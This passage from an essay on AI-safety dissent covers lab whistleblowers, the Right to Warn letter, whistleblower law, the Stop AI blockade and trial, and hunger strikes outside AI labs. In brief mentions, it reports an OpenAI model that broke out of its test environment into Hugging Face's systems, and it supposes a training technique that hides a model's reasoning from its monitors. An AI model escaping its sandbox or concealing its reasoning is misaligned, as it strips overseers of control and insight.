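OpenAI also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He belonged to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The technology publication The Information reported at the time that the company had accused him of leaking.

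Aschenbrenner gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he shared the memo with some board members, which displeased the company's leaders and led to a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was a major reason for firing him instead of warning him again. The alleged leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after checking it for sensitive material. According to him, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, a timescale he thought the company had already made public.

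OpenAI told the New York Times that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure. It also rejected his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined.

No independent inquiry has determined which account is right. If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI punished him for reporting to the board, the most widely accepted route, and used a minor breach of confidentiality as the pretext. If OpenAI is right, it enforced its rules against someone who had sent internal plans to outsiders. The facts both sides accept are consistent with either account. When a confidentiality rule covers most of what staff discuss with colleagues elsewhere, many people will break it, and the employer can choose which of them to dismiss.

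Sayidali and colleagues describe a later case with the same difficulty. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff will judge for themselves whether it was.

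### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees published an open letter. Eleven of them came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously, four of whom still worked at OpenAI. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak obligations to tell governments. Ordinary whistleblower law helps little, they wrote, because it deals with illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet subject to regulation. They asked companies to accept four principles:

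1. A company will not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by interfering with equity that people have already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

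In the fourth principle, the signatories accept that employees should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and should begin with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, they believe employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public. This is close to De George's requirement to try internal channels first, except that the company must have built an adequate one.

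Saunders, who signed the letter, illustrates the principle with a hypothetical employee called Eve. Her company promises to answer anonymous concerns within 30 days. She submits one, hears nothing in that time, and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as possible. Saunders considers this proper, but he thinks it would be wrong for her to skip a working process and post an angry thread containing trade secrets. He also rejects a reporting line that leads to a single board member who can identify the caller, so a company can't meet the letter's demands just by setting up a hotline.

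But he reads the fourth principle as covering all confidential information related to a concern, including the trade secrets that the third principle protects. On that reading, an employee who decides that the process has failed may disclose technical material, and the letter doesn't specify who checks that decision. A fixed deadline like Eve's would help, as would the outside body Saunders suggests, which would receive the details, keep them secret, and be able to announce that a company seems to be behaving irresponsibly.

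Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the most prominent scientists warning about AI, endorsed the letter. The press reception was more mixed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observes that the group made few specific allegations and that Microsoft denied one of them, but allows that confidentiality agreements might explain the vagueness. Microsoft had denied the group's most specific claim, Kokotajlo's statement that the company tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a joint safety board. It later confirmed the claim to the New York Times.

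### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him accusing the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his post had more than 125 million views.

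In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reports at length, he also tried to explain why people build something they fear. He thought that many at OpenAI had not taken the danger to heart, and that people at Anthropic understood it well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology first. He urged researchers to demand different conditions and was hopeful about agreements between American companies to limit the pace of development.

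Jacob Coxon exposed no misconduct at Anthropic, though some newspapers called him a whistleblower, as Kanchwala (2026) did in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Mint reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but worried about what the pressure to win would do later. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises a Wall Street Journal interview in which he described Anthropic's safety efforts as sincere. He had concluded that no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

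The closest Coxon came to disclosing anything was his remark that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He named nobody, so the remark is hard to check, but it got some support from inside the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger could write this under his own name, so he works under looser rules than the people who left OpenAI before May 2024, though one reply is weak evidence about a whole company.

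If Coxon had published internal documents, De George's conditions would count against him, because he had a forecast but no documented wrongdoing to report. He instead published an opinion, which requires little more than honesty. Davis's idea of complicity explains Coxon's decision better than harm prevention does, since Coxon said he no longer wanted to take part in the industry's rush towards self-improving systems.

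His finances drew more ridicule than his argument. He had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would vest, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford on 9 November, he called these shares "blood money" and admitted that he was reluctant to give them up, according to an AFP interview carried by Boursorama (2026). After people mocked him online, he pledged all the proceeds to AI safety organisations. The gift removes his personal stake, but the organisations will get more if OpenAI does well.

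By then Coxon had become a campaigner. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that at a protest outside Anthropic on 19 November, he called for a ban on recursive self-improvement and said that "the companies are the problem". He told AFP that the problem was now political rather than technical. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its share prospectus that it would be unsafe to let AI systems design their successors without supervision. So a leaked document would not have settled the dispute between Coxon and his former employer, which was about how to respond to a danger both had described in public.

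### The companies' case for confidentiality

People who fear AI have their own reasons to want AI companies to keep secrets. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, can run the model and remove its safeguards. Aschenbrenner complained that OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely. If an employee reveals a trade secret, such as a cheaper way to train powerful models, the employer loses money, but its rivals also speed up, and the community wants them to slow down.

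Confidentiality also affects what safety staff get to see. They need access to unreleased models, failed tests and frank accounts of incidents. Managers who expect safety staff to talk to reporters can protect themselves by showing them less, and the employees most likely to object to a danger would then be the last to learn of it. The same applies to outside evaluators. A leak that is justified on its own merits might still cause the next safety team to lose access, and De George's conditions barely take that harm into account.

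Saunders grants that companies have a legitimate interest in confidentiality, but says it shouldn't stop people from discussing risks with someone competent and independent. The strength of the companies' case also depends on what they want to hide. It is very strong for model weights, fairly strong for training methods, and weak for a manager's decision to ignore a test result. It doesn't support OpenAI's old exit agreement, because a ban on criticism protects no technical secret. Trust inside a company also depends on how managers treat reports. Staff who have seen managers punish a colleague for writing to the board have little reason to write to it themselves.

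### What the law protects in late 2026

The law mostly favours reporting routes that keep information from the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that develop the most advanced models when they report internally or to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so Tomas would probably qualify, but Coxon, a pretraining researcher, might not.

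The employee must reasonably believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the threshold for catastrophic risk, which they give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These provisions do not protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

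The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects public disclosure under certain conditions. People may go public if they have reported to the authorities and seen no appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months. They may also go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would fail to act or would expose them to retaliation. This is closer to the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter than anything in American law is. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. However, the directive protects reports of breaches, so it may not cover disclosures about a research programme that is frightening but lawful. It also probably does little for someone employed in San Francisco.

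The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Most importantly, it would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. That standard has protected federal employees for decades. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate why it matters with an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether present law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. The bill would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

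| Route | SB 53 (in force) | EU directive (in force) | Federal bill (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Protected | Protected | Would be protected |
| Regulator or other authority | Protected | Protected | Would be protected, as would reports to Congress |
| Press or open publication | Not protected | Protected on conditions | Not among the routes in the bill as introduced |

Congress has been slow to act on it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to speed up his own bill by unanimous consent in late September and that it was still pending on 5 November. The defence bill was also in difficulty, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security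 Outlook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and a new Congress sits from January 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

Even if the standard becomes law, it will not protect every warning. Tomas's test result points to a specific danger. Coxon's claim that the industry is gambling with everyone's lives describes a substantial danger, but a court might well find it too general to qualify.

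### Why the community honours them, and a hard case

The AI safety community tends to admire whistleblowers and disown saboteurs, though both can have the same fear and the same aim. Good intentions therefore can't explain the difference, and neither can personal sacrifice. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth, but a saboteur may risk prison, and the six anonymous signatories of the Right to Warn letter limited their risk without losing respect.

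A better explanation is that someone who discloses a danger leaves the decision to others, while someone who destroys a company's equipment makes it for them. Regulators, directors, journalists or voters can examine the whistleblower's claim and do nothing if it turns out to be false. Disclosure can still do lasting damage, for example to an innocent manager's reputation, but other people usually get a chance to correct the error.

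Another, less flattering explanation is that Kokotajlo and Coxon helped the cause while causing little trouble for anyone else in it, and neither broke the law by refusing a contract or resigning. The community hasn't often had to defend someone who revealed something truly dangerous.

Suppose the board ignores Tomas and he publishes the model's weights so that everyone can verify what it does. He signs his name and accepts the consequences. He has met several of the usual conditions, since the harm is serious, he has evidence and he has tried the internal route. But he has given anyone who downloads the file the means to make a pathogen, and he can't take it back. When somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a public forum in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers, copies spread beyond the company's control. LLaMA was weak by present standards,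 and publishing Tomas's model would be far worse if he is right about what it can do.

Defenders of open models have a fair case for publishing the weights of a reasonably safe model. Some companies do so deliberately, and it lets independent researchers study the system without asking permission. Tomas can't use this defence, because his reason for publishing is that the model is dangerous.

The reasons for honouring whistleblowers therefore don't apply to him. Nobody else can now decide whether the danger should spread, or correct his mistake. He broke the condition that a whistleblower disclose no more than necessary. A summary of the results would have been enough for a reporter, and a regulator could have examined the full tests in private.

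Disclosing training methods is harder to judge than disclosing weights. A researcher named Ines, for example, might discover that her company has made a model more capable with a technique that also hides the model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. She couldn't explain the danger properly without describing the technique, and a rival who read her description might copy it. An independent body of the kind Saunders proposes could study the details and issue a general warning. Without one, Ines would have to choose between a public warning too vague for anyone to check and one detailed enough for other companies to use.

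## Blockades, hunger strikes and other civil disobedience

Most people who block an AI company's doors have no secret to disclose and want others to act on a danger that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have already described. Many break the law, usually in front of cameras, and then wait for the police. Philosophers define civil disobedience fairly strictly, and AI protests only partly fit the definition.

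### Rawls's definition

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the standard account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Suppose Anna, the nurse who fears extinction, chains herself to the gate of a data centre. Rawls would count this as civil disobedience if it met six conditions.

- **Public.** Anna acts openly and explains her reasons, ideally with notice. If she damaged the gate at night and went home, she would fail this condition.
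- **Non-violent.** She neither injures nor threatens anyone. Rawls sees civil disobedience as a form of address to other citizens, and people who feel threatened stop listening.
- **Conscientious.** She acts on a sincere conviction about justice that other citizens could share, and not for private gain.
- **Against the law.** She breaks a law, though it need not be the one she objects to. Trespass is enough. Nobody can disobey the absence of an AI treaty.
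- **Aimed at change.** She wants a different law or government policy.
- **Accepting the penalty.** She stays for the police and accepts the legal consequences, which shows that she respects the law in general.

An act can meet all six and still be wrong. Rawls thinks protesters must also be protesting a clear and substantial injustice, and should normally have tried legal means in good faith first. He also thinks that several groups with equally good cases for disobedience should coordinate, because too much of it at once could weaken respect for the law. In practice this advice is close to the principle of conformity, though Rawls is worried about disorder rather than error, which is the concern of Bostrom and colleagues.

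Rawls wrote about civil disobedience in a nearly just state that denies some citizens their basic liberties. The protesters appeal to principles the majority already accepts and ask it to live up to them. AI protesters have a harder task. Almost everyone agrees that nobody should gamble with everyone else's lives, but people disagree about whether AI companies are doing so. That is largely a question of fact, and Anna adds no evidence by chaining herself to a gate. She can at most persuade people to look at the existing evidence.

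### Delmas's defence of uncivil disobedience

Candice Delmas, who treats leaks of state secrets as a kind of political vigilantism, drops several of Rawls's conditions in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). She calls disobedience "uncivil" when people act covertly, evade punishment, hide their names, use some violence or set out to offend. People who helped slaves escape in nineteenth-century America broke the law in secret and tried not to get caught. They would have failed if they had announced their plans and waited for the police, and hardly anyone now thinks they acted wrongly.

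Delmas argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law can also be reasons for breaking it. For example, some philosophers say we should obey because we have a duty to help people in danger, and a working legal system protects everyone. But if the law shields those who create the danger, the same duty may require resistance. She still expects people who resist to respect others' basic interests and choose the least harmful course that could work.

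Delmas's argument applies most naturally to AI through the duty to help people in danger. A passer-by who hears screams from a locked house may break a window, but Anna relies on a forecast that experts dispute rather than direct evidence. Delmas would not require Anna to act openly or accept punishment, but Anna would still need good evidence. Acting secretly would also remove a useful check on her judgement, because someone who acts openly and stays for the police has to defend the act to people who disagree. This check is especially valuable where many people could act alone on a mistaken estimate.

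### Why Stop AI left PauseAI

Guido Reichstadter had practised civil disobedience for years before he turned to AI. In June 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, and UnHerd reports that they bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI didn't allow. They started Stop AI so that they could use both.

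PauseAI's rule has a reasonable basis. The group wants governments to ban something profitable, and a ban only works if people obey laws they dislike. Campaigners who pick which laws to obey are badly placed to ask this of companies. Rawls would reply that people who break one law and accept their punishment still uphold the law in general. This reply suits some members of Stop AI better than others, since the group's indifference to criminal records isn't the same as respect for the law.

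The groups also disagree about what works. Stop AI's members write on their website that non-violent movements can succeed quickly when enough people cooperate. Too few have so far, and two press conferences the group held about its most important trial drew about 20 supporters each. PauseAI has grown faster without breaking the law. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that 681 people volunteered in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, up from about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident that summer. This growth mostly reflects alarming news, so it doesn't prove that PauseAI's tactics are better, but it gives the group little reason to change them.

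UnHerd reported that Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but the group says it removed him. By 2026 he was speaking at its events again.

### The blockade of OpenAI

Stop AI's best-known blockade took place on 22 February 2025 at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The group said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. It demanded that OpenAI close and, as usual, that AGI be banned.

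The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors* summarises the evidence the jury later heard. The protesters chained and locked the front door and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they were on private property and could continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away. They refused to move. Officers cut the chain, and KTVU reports three arrests for trespassing.

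The officers' offer weakened the protesters' legal position. The protesters could have said everything they wanted to from the pavement, so by staying they chose to obstruct the entrance.

One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher and former union organiser from Berkeley. Prosecutors charged her with trespass, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Stop AI had planned since 2024 to argue in court that its blockades were necessary, and it wanted Sam Altman as a witness. In November 2025 an investigator served Altman with a subpoena on stage, during a public event with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Stop AI announced that a jury of ordinary people would be asked about the threat of extinction for the first time.

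Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that the court quashed the subpoena for Altman in December, though Kaufmyn hoped to have it reissued. She faced up to a year in jail and guessed that she would get about 30 days. "I'm willing to accept the consequences", she said. Serving the subpoena was a lawful stunt, and it got more attention than the opening of the trial. The subpoena had made national headlines, whereas Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at her press conference on the morning of the hearing.

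### The verdict and the reaction to it

CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reported in June that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that, according to her lawyer, the judge dismissed the count of interfering with a business on First Amendment grounds. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, starting on 14 August. She also has to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she can work off with 128 hours of community service. Democracy Now! introduced her as the first person believed to have gone to jail for protesting against AI development.

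The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end. Her concern has some basis, since a locked door can trap people in a fire, but none of the four charges accused Kaufmyn of endangering anyone.

*Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) defends her by arguing that citizens may have a responsibility to disrupt as well as a right to protest. Holdo cites Jürgen Habermas, who thought civil disobedience helps keep a democracy alive, and Clarissa Hayward, who argues that disruption forces people to confront things they have a motive to ignore. Hayward's argument applies fairly well to the many people who have heard the warnings about AI and would rather not think about them, but less well to those who have thought about the warnings and disagree.

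Holdo also moves too quickly from defending protest to defending obstruction. The police had offered Kaufmyn a place to protest, and the case was about whether she could lock the door. Holdo writes that scholars of democracy have never seriously disputed the value of protest, which may be true but doesn't address that question.

After the verdict she said Stop AI would shift its focus to City Hall, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". Rawls described civil disobedience as meant to change laws or government policy, which a blockade of a private company does only indirectly, so the new focus brings the group closer to his account.

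### What a necessity defence must prove

The necessity defence excuses a crime that someone commits to prevent a greater harm. The textbook example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. In California, defendants have to prove that it is more likely than not that:

1. they acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else;
2. they had no adequate legal alternative;
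3. their act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided;
4. they actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
5. a reasonable person would have believed the same;
6. they did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Kaufmyn could probably meet the fourth and sixth requirements without much trouble. The others are difficult for anyone who fears a disaster that may come in several years or not at all.

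The usual objection is that a distant danger isn't an emergency. Defenders of the blockade can reasonably answer that the law requires an emergency mainly because people who have time can usually find a legal way to prevent the harm. If a superintelligence could not be switched off once it existed, the last chance to prevent the harm would come well before the harm. But this defense also requires that no legal means were left by February 2025, when the protesters could still lobby, sue, publish and march. Courts generally don't treat a failure to persuade the government as the absence of a legal alternative.

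It is even harder to show that locking a door prevents extinction. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and one blockade lowers it by a billionth of its value, the expected saving among eight billion people is 8,000,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.000000001, or 0.8 lives. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and it could be negative if the blockade annoyed the public. If this calculation excused a trespass, it would also excuse almost any minor offence by anyone who feared a large enough catastrophe. The necessity defence requires a reasonable belief that the act was needed to prevent the harm, and a tiny change in probability doesn't support that belief.

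American courts disagree about when protesters can use the necessity defence. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against people who had obstructed a tax office in Arizona to protest against American policy in El Salvador. It held that necessity can never excuse breaking one law to protest against a different law or policy, partly because Congress can always change the policy. The ruling doesn't bind California's state courts, where Kaufmyn stood trial. In 2021, the supreme court of Washington state allowed a pastor who had blocked trains carrying coal and oil to argue that climate change made his action necessary, so an uncertain and gradual danger doesn't rule out the defence everywhere.

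Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness at Kaufmyn's trial. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) reports that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. Jurors don't give reasons for a guilty verdict, so it doesn't show what they thought about extinction. They could have believed all of Russell's evidence and still thought that locking a door was no remedy. Kaufmyn said the result made her "disappointed in humans".

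### The hunger strikes of 2025

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, with a folding chair and a chalkboard. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop what they were doing and repair the harm already done. Gazetteer SF reports that he specifically wanted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to meet him, acknowledge the existential risks and call for an end to the technology's development. After 30 days Amodei had not responded, and Reichstadter ended the strike because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

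Michaël Trazzi, who later organised the Stop the AI Race marches, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days after Reichstadter. He asked DeepMind's staff to do everything in their power to stop the race towards more powerful AI. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reports that he fainted, then stopped on the advice of two doctors, while another striker, Denys Sheremet, planned to continue.

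DeepMind did not respond either. Business Insider and The Verge, among others, covered the strikes, but Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* describes Reichstadter's strike as a failure because Anthropic kept developing its models.

About a year later Anthropic came close to meeting one of Reichstadter's demands when it told investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence that his strike worked, because companies that sell shares list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's leaders had spoken about catastrophic risks long before he arrived. The strikes may have done more for the movement. In March 2026 Trazzi brought nearly 200 people, including Reichstadter, to a lawful march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

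### The argument over hunger strikes

A hunger strike on a public pavement usually breaks no law, so it isn't civil disobedience in Rawls's sense. Members of the LessWrong and Effective Altruism forums still argued about hunger strikes, because they affect how outsiders see everyone in the field.

Defenders of the hunger strike value it as a costly signal, an act that someone is unlikely to perform without believing in the cause. Suppose a passer-by thinks AI campaigners are as likely as not to believe their own warnings, and that a believer is 20 times as likely as a pretender to fast for a month. After seeing Reichstadter's fast, the passer-by should put the odds that he is sincere at 20 to 1, or about 95 per cent. A forum reader who was already 99 per cent sure of his sincerity learns almost nothing. Neither learns much about whether the warnings are true, since sincere people have also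 starved themselves for mistaken causes.

One sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the signal would mostly reach people who already agreed, because few others were paying attention to AI safety. He also suggested, cynically, that the hidden purpose might be to show loyalty to the radical part of the movement. That motive is hard to test, but Reichstadter's past counts against it. In April 2022 he fasted for two weeks outside a mayor's offices in Miami over climate change, when loyalty to AI radicals could not have been his reason.

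Hunger strikes can also be coercive. In 1932 Gandhi fasted in prison against a plan to give India's lowest castes a separate electorate. Their leader, B. R. Ambedkar, gave way within days, partly because he feared reprisals against his people if Gandhi died. Nobody at Anthropic was in a comparable position, and the sceptic on the forum saw no chance that Reichstadter could force the company to do anything. This lack of leverage made the strike harder to justify practically but easier to defend morally, so the complaints that it was useless and that it was blackmail cannot both be fully right.

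Hunger strikes can seriously harm or kill the striker. Trazzi fainted, and ten Irish republican prisoners died on hunger strike in 1981. Adults are entitled to take such risks for a cause, but a person who expects AI to kill everyone soon may value their own future too little. Supporters who praise one fast may encourage the next person to try a longer one, so they have some responsibility for a striker's safety even if the striker alone made the decision.

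Many readers wondered why Reichstadter had chosen Anthropic, which they considered more careful than its rivals. A supporter on LessWrong replied that Stop AI's members had already got into trouble at OpenAI, where guards would probably have removed him sooner. The supporter added that many Anthropic employees care about safety and might argue about the strike among themselves. Choosing Anthropic makes sense if the aim is to influence staff, but companies may learn that hiring people who worry about safety attracts protesters. Reichstadter himself thinks no company has a right to build these systems, which makes the comparison less important.

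Hunger strikes also raise the question of what a striker owes to colleagues who think the strike will hurt the cause. The unilateralist's curse applies here too. If 100 campaigners are willing to fast and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a harmful fast would help, the probability that at least one goes ahead is about 87 per cent. A strike is therefore weak evidence that anyone else in the movement thought it wise.

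This seems to me too weak a reason for a veto, however.

Most of the harm from a hunger strike falls on the striker, and any damage to the movement's reputation is probably small and temporary. Anyone planning one should ask for objections and answer them, but needn't wait for majority support, especially when some of the objectors work for the company being protested.

### The protests of autumn 2026

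By the second half of 2026, more people were willing to take disruptive action. In August, 13 students occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington for two hours before they were hauled out (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

In London, Pull the Plug now openly advocates direct action, according to Formosa Deportiva. One of its members climbed on a chair at an AI conference and gave a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram. A few weeks later, four members went to a technology industry dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was speaking. They unfurled a banner and shouted until people wrestled them out of the door. One of them, a 28-year-old bartender called Emma who had never taken direct action before, said she wanted to show people they need not feel powerless. The group has about 300 members and an anonymous funder who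 works in the AI industry.

These disruptions may not have been illegal. Trespass alone is usually a civil matter in England, though trespassers who deliberately disrupt a lawful activity can be committing a crime. Unlike a blockade, the disruptions lasted only minutes and stopped nobody from working.

The largest companies became more prominent targets when they went public. Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November, and KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* describes two rallies outside Anthropic's headquarters that day. Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon spoke at the first, a lawful protest against recursive self-improvement that included former researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. At noon, members of Stop AI sat down in front of the entrance. Police arrested four of them at the request of the building's owner, took them to a station and issued citations.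 Reichstadter called the protest a first step towards "mass collective action".

The well-known speakers could stand on the same pavement as Stop AI and make the same demand without adopting its tactics. This may suit both sides, since the blockaders gain an audience and the speakers avoid arrest. It also makes it harder for the public to tell the groups apart, which is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to be known for obeying the law.

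A few days later Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one was met. He wants a warning that AI might kill everyone, and Anthropic could meet at least one of the conditions on its own. Reichstadter had asked the company to abandon its main business, which it was never going to do for one man. Callender's conditions give him a better chance of winning a concession. He was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day.

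### Urgency and tactics

*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) opens with the example of Callender's strike and describes a gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. Critics sometimes conclude from this gap that the advocates don't believe their own warnings.

There are more ordinary explanations. Someone who thinks a blockade would backfire has no reason to join one, however frightened they are. A researcher who is arrested can also lose a visa, a job or a contact in government, and people who think those things help reduce the risk will want to keep them. But these reasons are also convenient, because they favour staying in a comfortable job, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they are the real ones.

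Distrust of the public probably plays a part as well. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, complains that some people around her think of the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god one could awaken". People who fear involving the public will naturally prefer private briefings to protests outside offices. Grace doesn't think public involvement is very dangerous, and she thinks stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding too much regulation. KTVU quoted Grace, a researcher in Berkeley, in its report on the protests of 19 November, so she has acted on her opinion.

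David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, said at Kaufmyn's press conference that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads" and urged people to take direct, non-violent action immediately. Stop AI's press coordinator described Evitable as loosely affiliated with the group.

### Do the protesters belong?

The tests of ends, means and recognition give different answers for these protests.

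| Protest | Ends | Means | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blockade, 2025 | Preventing extinction, alongside other political aims | Breaks PauseAI's code but fits Stop AI's | Support from some prominent researchers |
| Hunger strikes, 2025 and 2026 | Preventing extinction | Break neither group's written rules if they stay lawful | Divided opinion on the forums |
| Anthropic blockade, 2026 | Preventing extinction | Breaks PauseAI's code but fits Stop AI's | Well-known figures at the lawful rally beside it |
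| Pull the Plug's disruptions | A mixture of extinction and present harms | Conflict with PauseAI's ban on direct action | PauseAI has marched with the group |

Kaufmyn's aims are less clear than the table suggests. She told UnHerd that the AI problem exists because "we have corporations running the world" and that for her the protest was about being anti-establishment and anti-fascist. She also fears extinction, but she might well have blocked OpenAI's door without that fear. Emma's concerns are closer to the field's usual ones, although many safety researchers would not consider her group part of the field.

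PauseAI and Stop AI wrote their rules with violence and lawbreaking in mind, so the rules offer little guidance on hunger strikes, which are legal and harm only the striker. People had to judge the strikes for themselves, and forum users could not agree.

Public support for the blockaders doesn't follow the groups' written rules either. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, called Kaufmyn's trial farcical because a 69-year-old woman was going to jail for non-violent protest while the heads of AI companies were not. His institute is the largest funder of PauseAI, which would not have let her lock the door. But objecting to her punishment, as Tegmark did, is a weaker step than recommending what she did. Krueger, by contrast, asked people to take direct action themselves.

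## Sabotage of property, equipment and data

Wynd Kaufmyn chained OpenAI's front door shut, but she broke nothing inside and stayed until the police came. A saboteur, by contrast, usually damages or secretly impairs something to stop an activity and then tries not to get caught.

Suppose Anna goes back to the data centre at night, damages some equipment and goes home. Her act doesn't meet two of Rawls's conditions for civil disobedience, because she neither acts openly nor accepts the penalty. Someone who sits in a doorway is also trying to change other people's minds, whereas broken equipment stops the work even if Anna has persuaded nobody.

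Sabotage is usually secret, but it does not have to be. In 1980 eight Christian peace activists, the Plowshares Eight, damaged parts for nuclear missiles at a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania and waited for the police to arrest them. This was sabotage, though some people would also call it civil disobedience. Whether sabotage is also violence against people depends on who is in danger. If Anna damages a machine and starts a fire while a night guard is in the building, she has put the guard at risk, even if she only meant to harm machines.

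PauseAI's code rules out sabotage because it is illegal. Stop AI accepts lawbreaking but promises never to turn violent, so its promise excludes sabotage only if damaging property counts as violence.

### Is damaging property violence?

Official definitions differ on whether violence includes force against property. The World Health Organization defines violence as the use of force or power against oneself, another person or a group, and does not mention property. One US federal statute includes force against property in its definition of a "crime of violence", but the FBI classes arson as a property crime in its statistics.

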